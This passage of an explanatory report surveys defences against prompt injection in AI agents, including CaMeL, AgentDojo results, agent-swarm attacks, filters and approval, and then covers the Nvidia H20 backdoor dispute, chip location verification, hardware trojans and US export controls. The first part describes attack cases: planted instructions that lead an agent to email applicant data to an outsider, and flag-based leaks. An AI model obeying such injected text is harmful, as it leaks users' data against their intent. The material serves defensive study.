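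The same rule would stop the legitimate email if nobody had given the client permission to read the budget. If the attacker inserted the address of a colleague who does have permission, the budget would go to the wrong person, because the rule checks permission and not what the user meant.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, which it hides as instructions in the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts the benchmark for groups of agents that delegate work to each other, and tests each model with 949 attacks.

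| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on two older models, but few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show it is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model may still work. They ran CaMeL without any rules on where data could go, so these results come only from separating planning from reading.

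In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the rules off and on, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the rules off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and the agents finished 67% and 71% of ordinary tasks. With the rules on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but both agents finished only 37.5% of ordinary tasks.

The benchmark understates the value of the rules, which makes the trade look worse than it is. In 97 of its 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the user's program would never contain, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary. The rules matter mainly in the other 47, where the program already uses the tool the attacker needs and the attacker only has to change a value. An attacker who knew that the target used CaMeL would concentrate on attacks of this second kind.

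Other reruns found a similar loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the full benchmark but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL for this test themselves, so it may have performed below its potential. CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025).

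Some tasks fail even without strict rules because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can find the date in a calendar entry by reading it, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance, so developers must document what every tool returns. On a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Better planners may therefore reduce this loss further. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls. Somebody also has to maintain a rule for each tool.

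### What CaMeL cannot stop

Some requests tell an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, and an attacker has rewritten the file, an agent that does what the user asked will make the wrong payment. Garby and colleagues found this case among the few attacks that succeeded against several systems of this type. They think no defence that only tracks where data came from can prevent it.

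CaMeL also does not guarantee that the reading model's answer is true. An attacker can get the model to produce a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a line telling the reader to forward the document to an outside address. The agent can't forward it, but the line may appear in the summary and persuade the user to forward it.

The tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that should not reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a limit. It starts with a flag set to "rich" and clears the flag only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the interpreter does not mark the flag as secret. A later line can send an email that depends on the flag. Each run leaks only one fact, but repeated runs can leak more.

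CaMeL also checks its rules one step at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these rules can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run, for example that an agent which opens public access to a folder must eventually remove that access.

Prompt injection can also pass from one agent to another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, such an attack worked even though each agent used CaMeL correctly. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept this text away from their planning models. The second then included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from the user and added the email to the outsider.

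This fault explains every successful attack in the CaMeL column of the table. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack on the benchmark succeeded. The change lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

### Training models to ignore injected text

Training is the easiest defence for customers because it comes with the model and does not restrict which tasks an agent can do. How well it works depends heavily on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes attacks by a team of AI agents on seven models in 100 scenarios. The attackers had up to 320 attempts at each scenario and used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacking model in the study.

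| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the others, so training and greater ability can help a lot. But its score depended on the attacker. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts, so a developer who had tested only with that attacker would have reported a perfect score. Argon's results may also get worse as stronger attacking models become available.

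Unusually, the attacker in these scenarios wanted a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model keeps to its user's request, separately from whether it detects a crime. A model might refuse more often if the injected text contained an instruction to steal files. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model.

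*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker's goal is close to the user's own task. With three tries, attacks with AgentDojo's fixed goals succeeded 1.5% of the time on both Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 2.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that sought only an incorrect result close to the real task succeeded 7.5%, 10.9% and 32.4% of the time, respectively. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, would probably do little against many of these attacks, because the user's program already contains the tool the attacker needs.

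People can still break current models, though less often per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Developers seem to learn from such contests. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

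### Filters, permissions and human approval

A filter is easy to add and doesn't limit the kinds of task the agent can do, but EchoLeak got past one, and adaptive attackers beat all four separate filters in the retest of twelve defences. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword a command. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on, a weaker attacker than Argon got through in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. They did not repeat the test without those defences, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the defences stopped.

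Limited permissions can protect data even when an injection succeeds. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Copilot could not have opened internal files with a stranger's email in its prompt, and EchoLeak would have failed. But Copilot also couldn't have compared a client's email with the contract on file, which is the kind of task people buy it for. A company could instead remove another part of Willison's trifecta, for example by letting the assistant read both documents but blocking all outside links and images in its replies.

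Finer-grained permissions preserve more of an agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* also tested Progent, a system that limits which tools an agent may call and with what values. With Progent, the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as with CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded. An attack success rate of 3% may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it is far too high for one that makes bank transfers.

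Human approval can let through legitimate tasks that strict rules would block, such as sending the budget to a new client. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 measurement of how often users notice a malicious request among routine ones. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many confirmations start approving them without reading. They suggest letting agents read non-sensitive material freely, asking for a quick confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible, such as a payment. The confirmation also needs to show where the data came from and who could have changed it, which CaMeL's interpreter already knows how to determine from the information it has. "Send budget to this address?" is easy to approve, but adding "This address comes from notes that six people can edit" gives the user a reason to check.

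User approval only covers actions that the designers recognise as risky. It would not have stopped EchoLeak unless Microsoft had thought to require approval before loading an image.

Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, asks the user for input less often. Its planning model decides which untrusted values the task requires it to accept, and marks them in the program before the system reads any outside text. With GPT-5.2, Randori finished 75% of the ordinary banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both when the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed. Randori balances usefulness and security much better than CaMeL does with its rules on, although Garby and colleagues tested it on only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. A planner that accepts too many values would also weaken the protection.

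David C also advises companies to log what the model reads and does, because failed tool calls may reveal an attacker's early attempts. But an attacker who rents the same model and practises on it elsewhere may leave only the successful attempt in the victim's logs.

David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which led to a decade of breaches because developers had built databases into websites before they learned to protect them. A company can apply his advice to individual actions. For example, it might let an agent draft a payment from an emailed invoice but have ordinary software reject any bank account the company hasn't already verified by other means.

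## Trust in the chip: the dispute over Nvidia's H20

All of these defences run on processors that their owners can't look inside. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip there.

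### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the statement in which the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. The regulator acted under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report carried by CTV News, describes the concern that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

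The regulator gave little public evidence for its concerns. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions allegations of serious security risks in Nvidia's chips, and calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. The regulator also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It did not name the experts and appears to have published no test results, suspicious firmware or network records from an actual H20.

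Lawmakers had made the proposal, but Congress had not passed it. Because it would have applied to future exports, it was a reason to worry about later shipments but provided little evidence about chips already in China.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders can't check this because the chip's design and most of Nvidia's firmware are closed-source.

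A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs notes, but this one soon had commercial consequences. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. The notices don't show that inspectors had found a problem with the chip, because China also wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The regulator does not appear to have published a conclusion.

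### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act*, the proposal behind the dispute, in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The regulator's fear of remote shutdown therefore had some basis in the bill, though only as a subject for study.

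Later versions were milder. In August, the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) received an amendment that extended the deadline for location verification to a year. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

News reports differed on what the committee had approved. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from the House select committee on China, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not impose location tracking or remote shutdown on chipmakers.

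A version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is closer to the Korean account. Exported chips would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them, but the Commerce Department could choose among several:

- regular audits or stock counts at the customer's site;
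- statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it still controls all the chips;
- signals between the chip and a server at a known location;
- any other method that gives "significant confidence".

The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on use outside a set area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks, but it does not ban such requirements. The department would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years and could then require them. It could also waive the rules if they hurt American competitiveness too much.

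Some supporters of chip tracking think the bill has become too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that a company expecting a "periodic" audit could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill becomes law. Rehman has no legal training, but the deadlines in the bill's June text support the calculation.

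The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by 11 November. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the act in the final package. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this version requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

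### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check doesn't need a satellite receiver. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay, which developers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, the one it uses for attestation, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time t. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

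d ≤ ct/2,

where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply that returns in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and signing takes time.

A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Malaysia by routing its traffic through a Malaysian computer. That computer doesn't have the key, so it must forward the random number to Shenzhen, which adds delay. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the key, because an ordinary computer near the landmark can then sign the replies. TEE.fail extracted keys from CPUs, not GPUs, but it shows why nobody should assume that a key will stay inside a chip that an adversary owns.

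What a reply time proves also depends on where the server is. Mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi proves very little, because a signal could travel to Guangzhou, about 800 kilometres away, and back through a direct fibre in about 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply there would have to arrive in under 1 millisecond to rule out mainland China. Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

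Slow networks cause false alarms in location verification. If the government checked 100,000 chips a day and 0.1% of those in permitted locations replied too late, it would have about 100 false alarms to investigate daily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. Repeating failed checks would remove many of these alarms, because congestion usually passes, but it wouldn't help a data centre with a permanently slow connection.

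A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and its failure to respond doesn't show whether it is in China, in a warehouse or broken. It could still prompt an inspection, which would be useful for a shipment of 10,000 GPUs but hardly worthwhile for one. Chinese companies may also use chips that pass the check by renting them over the internet.

### What Nvidia has offered since

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it described as opt-in and installed by the customer. The software reports data such as power use and errors, and can show where each GPU is. TechSpot reports that it can't disable a GPU or change how it works. Nvidia released the product, Fleet Intelligence, more widely in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server sends data to the company's cloud service, which can also check the GPU's attestation.

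In public, the industry continued to oppose compulsory tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

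On 30 November, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery but has not named a penalty for refusing.

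The software judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, so they do not sign their reports, and a dishonest owner who controls the server could more easily falsify those reports. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify location during audits.

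### Where a hidden function could enter

Nvidia's software is visible to the customer, whereas a hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit. Like a backdoor in a model, it usually has a trigger, and it also has a payload that does the damage, such as leaking a key or stopping the chip. Many companies contribute to a modern processor, so a trojan can enter at several stages.

| Stage | Who could make the change | Example |
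|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company's staff, or an intruder in its design tools | An undocumented command that stops the chip |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | A supplier of ready-made parts, such as a memory controller | A flaw in a block that the chip company can't fully inspect |
| Factory | The foundry that manufactures the chip from the finished layout | Extra transistors in an unused space |
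| Packaging and shipping | Anyone who handles the chip or its circuit board | Replaced firmware, or an extra component on the board |

Counterfeits are a more ordinary problem. A dishonest seller may pass off a used chip as new or label a slower chip as a faster model, and a factory may secretly make more chips than the customer ordered. The buyer gets a less reliable chip that may also have been altered. Speed tests and inspection of the chip's package catch many fakes. With recent GPUs, the buyer can also check the chip's signature, which a forger can't produce without a genuine key, although a worn-out genuine chip will still pass this check.

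Finding a trojan is much harder. A trojan that monitors 64 wires and stops the chip when one particular pattern of ones and zeros appears might need about 1,000 transistors. The main chip in the H20's generation has about 80 billion, so the trojan would account for about one in every 80 million.

### Testing and imaging

Ordinary factory tests look for manufacturing defects and would almost certainly never produce the trojan's pattern. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, and a tester trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Engineers can instead measure power use or timing for signs of extra circuitry, but such a small addition draws so little power that normal differences between clean chips can hide it. These measurements also usually need a chip known to be clean for comparison.

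In imaging, a laboratory inspects the circuit directly. It removes the chip's layers one by one, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. A large AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer has 32 trillion pixels, and a microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would take about 37 days to capture it. Several microscopes could share the work, but the chip has more than a dozen layers.

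The process also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If a manufacturer put the same trojan in every chip, one sample would be enough. If an attacker altered only 1% of a shipment, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Even then the laboratory might miss it, because researchers have designed trojans that change only the chemical treatment of a few transistors and leave the shapes and wires as they were.

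Comparing images of a chip with its design works only if the design can be trusted. Nvidia can check its foundry's work this way because it has its own design. A Chinese company that suspects Nvidia has no design it can trust, so it would have to work out from the images what billions of transistors do and decide whether an odd circuit is a backdoor, a debugging aid or a feature that Nvidia left switched off.

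### Protecting the design from the factory

With split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a second, more trusted factory adds the rest of the wiring. The first factory never sees the whole circuit, so it has trouble deciding where to put a trojan. It can still make good guesses about the missing wiring, because design software tends to place connected parts close together. The two factories also have to align their work to within nanometres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, which leaves little choice of a second factory.

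Logic locking adds gates to a chip that work correctly only after the designer loads a secret key. One such gate flips a signal whenever its key bit is wrong. A factory that makes extra chips can't sell them as working parts without the key. A 64-bit key has about 18 quintillion possible values, but an attacker with the circuit plan and one working chip can use a logic-solving program to choose inputs that rule out huge numbers of wrong keys at once. Newer designs resist this attack by making each wrong key fail on only a few inputs, but a chip with the wrong key may then work almost perfectly.

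Both methods protect a designer from a factory, but they don't help a buyer who distrusts the designer. Logic locking may make that buyer more suspicious, because the chip won't work until someone else supplies a key.

### Identifiers and roots of trust

A physical unclonable function turns tiny manufacturing differences into an identifier. Some memory cells, for instance, tend to start up as 0 and others as 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer records the pattern, and a customer can later check whether the chip produces it. Even the original factory can't deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern. Temperature and age flip some of the cells, so the system needs error correction. In other designs, the chip produces responses to many inputs, and an attacker who collects enough inputs and their responses can train a model to predict the rest.

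A buyer can use an unclonable identifier to confirm which chip they have, which helps against counterfeits and swaps. The identifier doesn't show whether the chip is safe, because a chip with a trojan has one that is just as hard to copy.

A hardware root of trust is a protected part of a chip, such as the security processor that checks a GPU's firmware at start-up. It can reject firmware that someone replaced during shipping. But the chip's manufacturer designed it and decides which firmware it accepts, so it can't reassure a customer who thinks the manufacturer added a backdoor.

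A suspicious buyer may get more protection by isolating the chips on a network with no direct outside connection and controlling every firmware update. A tracking function then can't send data out, and an ordinary shutdown command can't reach the chips. But a date or a pattern hidden in the data they process could still trigger sabotage, and chips that serve the public can't be fully isolated.

### Should governments require built-in controls?

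Supporters argue that chips are getting past the existing controls. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and says the bureau that enforces the rules has too few staff to stop this. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies often import the chips legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on. A location check could reveal that second journey, which a paper licence can't. The original Senate bill also says that better verification could let the United States relax its controls and send larger shipments to more countries.

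In an August 2025 post, Nvidia argued against hardware controls that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's consent. Someone who stole the signing key for a kill switch might be able to shut down every chip that accepted that key. Nvidia's mentions of hospital scanners and air-traffic radar are weak examples against the June text because it covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. A simultaneous shutdown of the world's AI data centres would still be very serious. A stolen location record would be much less harmful, though it could help a thief or saboteur choose a target.

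The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to Clipper, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, and says a flaw found in 1994 allowed unauthorised access through this backdoor. The flaw actually let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. Each message carried a field that government agents needed to find the key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. A user could try random values for it until the receiving device accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will evade a control than that outsiders will take it over.

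Owners can most easily trust a control if they can read its code and remove it, but a smuggler can then remove it just as easily. Building the control into the hardware makes it harder to evade but also harder for an honest buyer to inspect. Signed location replies are a reasonable compromise, and much easier to justify than a kill switch, because they use a key that the chip already has for attestation and don't let anyone turn the chip off.

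Even a modest control may drive buyers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he expects chip buyers to react the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because few companies can make a chip to rival Nvidia's best. But the Chinese regulator cited the lawmakers' proposal as a reason to distrust the H20, even though no such rule existed yet.

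## Access to chips: export controls from 2022 to November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has rewritten the rules several times as sellers and buyers found ways around them. It can do this because only a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States, allied countries and Taiwan, can do the hardest steps in making these chips.

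### How an accelerator is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe what the circuit should do, and design software turns the description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the layout to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Other companies stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon, with thousands of fine wires between them.

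TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects a pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength. The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.3, an older machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, and an EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, 0.33) prints them at about 12. A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times to get finer patterns, but every extra exposure takes time and causes more defects.

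| Step | Main suppliers | Is there a second source? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Yes, but switching is slow |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies such as Google | Yes, if the customer adapts its software |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Not quickly |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, among these three |
| Packaging | TSMC for most of Nvidia's chips | Limited |

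Samsung and Intel also have EUV factories, but engineers design a chip's layout for one factory's process, and adapting it to another usually takes a year or more. For a chip already in production, TSMC is therefore almost as hard to replace as ASML. The Associated Press notes that no country can build an advanced AI chip alone, and that ASML's machines depend on American parts and technology.

This dependence lets the United States control some chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan if its makers used certain American software or equipment. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, even in a phone call or on a factory tour, according to the chip industry's trade association (SEMI, 2026).

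### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, the rule restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories. A chip needed a licence if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links.

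In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does about 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400. A data-centre chip needs a licence at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 is at more than three times the threshold and the H20 is at about half of it. Including the bit length stops a company from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different bit length, because a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP from either figure.

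BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips into an equally powerful system. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres is under the TPP limit of 4,800, but its density of 10 is well over the density limit of 5.92. The H20 has lower performance and a large area, so its density is about 3.

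Neither measure counts memory speed, which matters a lot when a model writes a reply. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 48. The H100 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, but the rule left China with a chip that was very good at running finished models.

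### The H20 and H200 licences

BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It kept the older controls on China.

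In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence even for the H20, which halted sales. The administration reversed this decision in July, and within weeks the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. On 15 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began considering them case by case, under conditions set out in BIS (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States, the buyer had to screen its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment. Because the chips passed through the United States for testing, the government could also collect a 25% duty on them.

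Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's push for chip independence while newer Nvidia chips stayed out of reach. But that same week in January, Chinese customs officials stopped the H200 at the border, and the authorities told companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary, according to NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*.

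Some chips later reached China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, says that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their entry. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and H20. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but she gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

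### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

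In May 2026 BIS addressed a related gap, in which companies buy chips through a branch abroad. According to Quartz (2026), BIS said that a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence just as its parent does, and has needed one since 2023.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November. Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s, exceed the limit.

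A Chinese developer can still do useful work below that limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. On 758 such chips, that would take about five months. Training a current leading model would take far longer. A developer can't avoid the limit just by splitting the work among several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one.

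If a data centre won't say who its users are and who owns those users, BIS presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation. If the data centre's operator starts renting chips it already owns to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule has several other parts, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarise:

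- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American and the seller files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has a similar rule with exceptions for approved companies.
- Chip factories and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own design made abroad.
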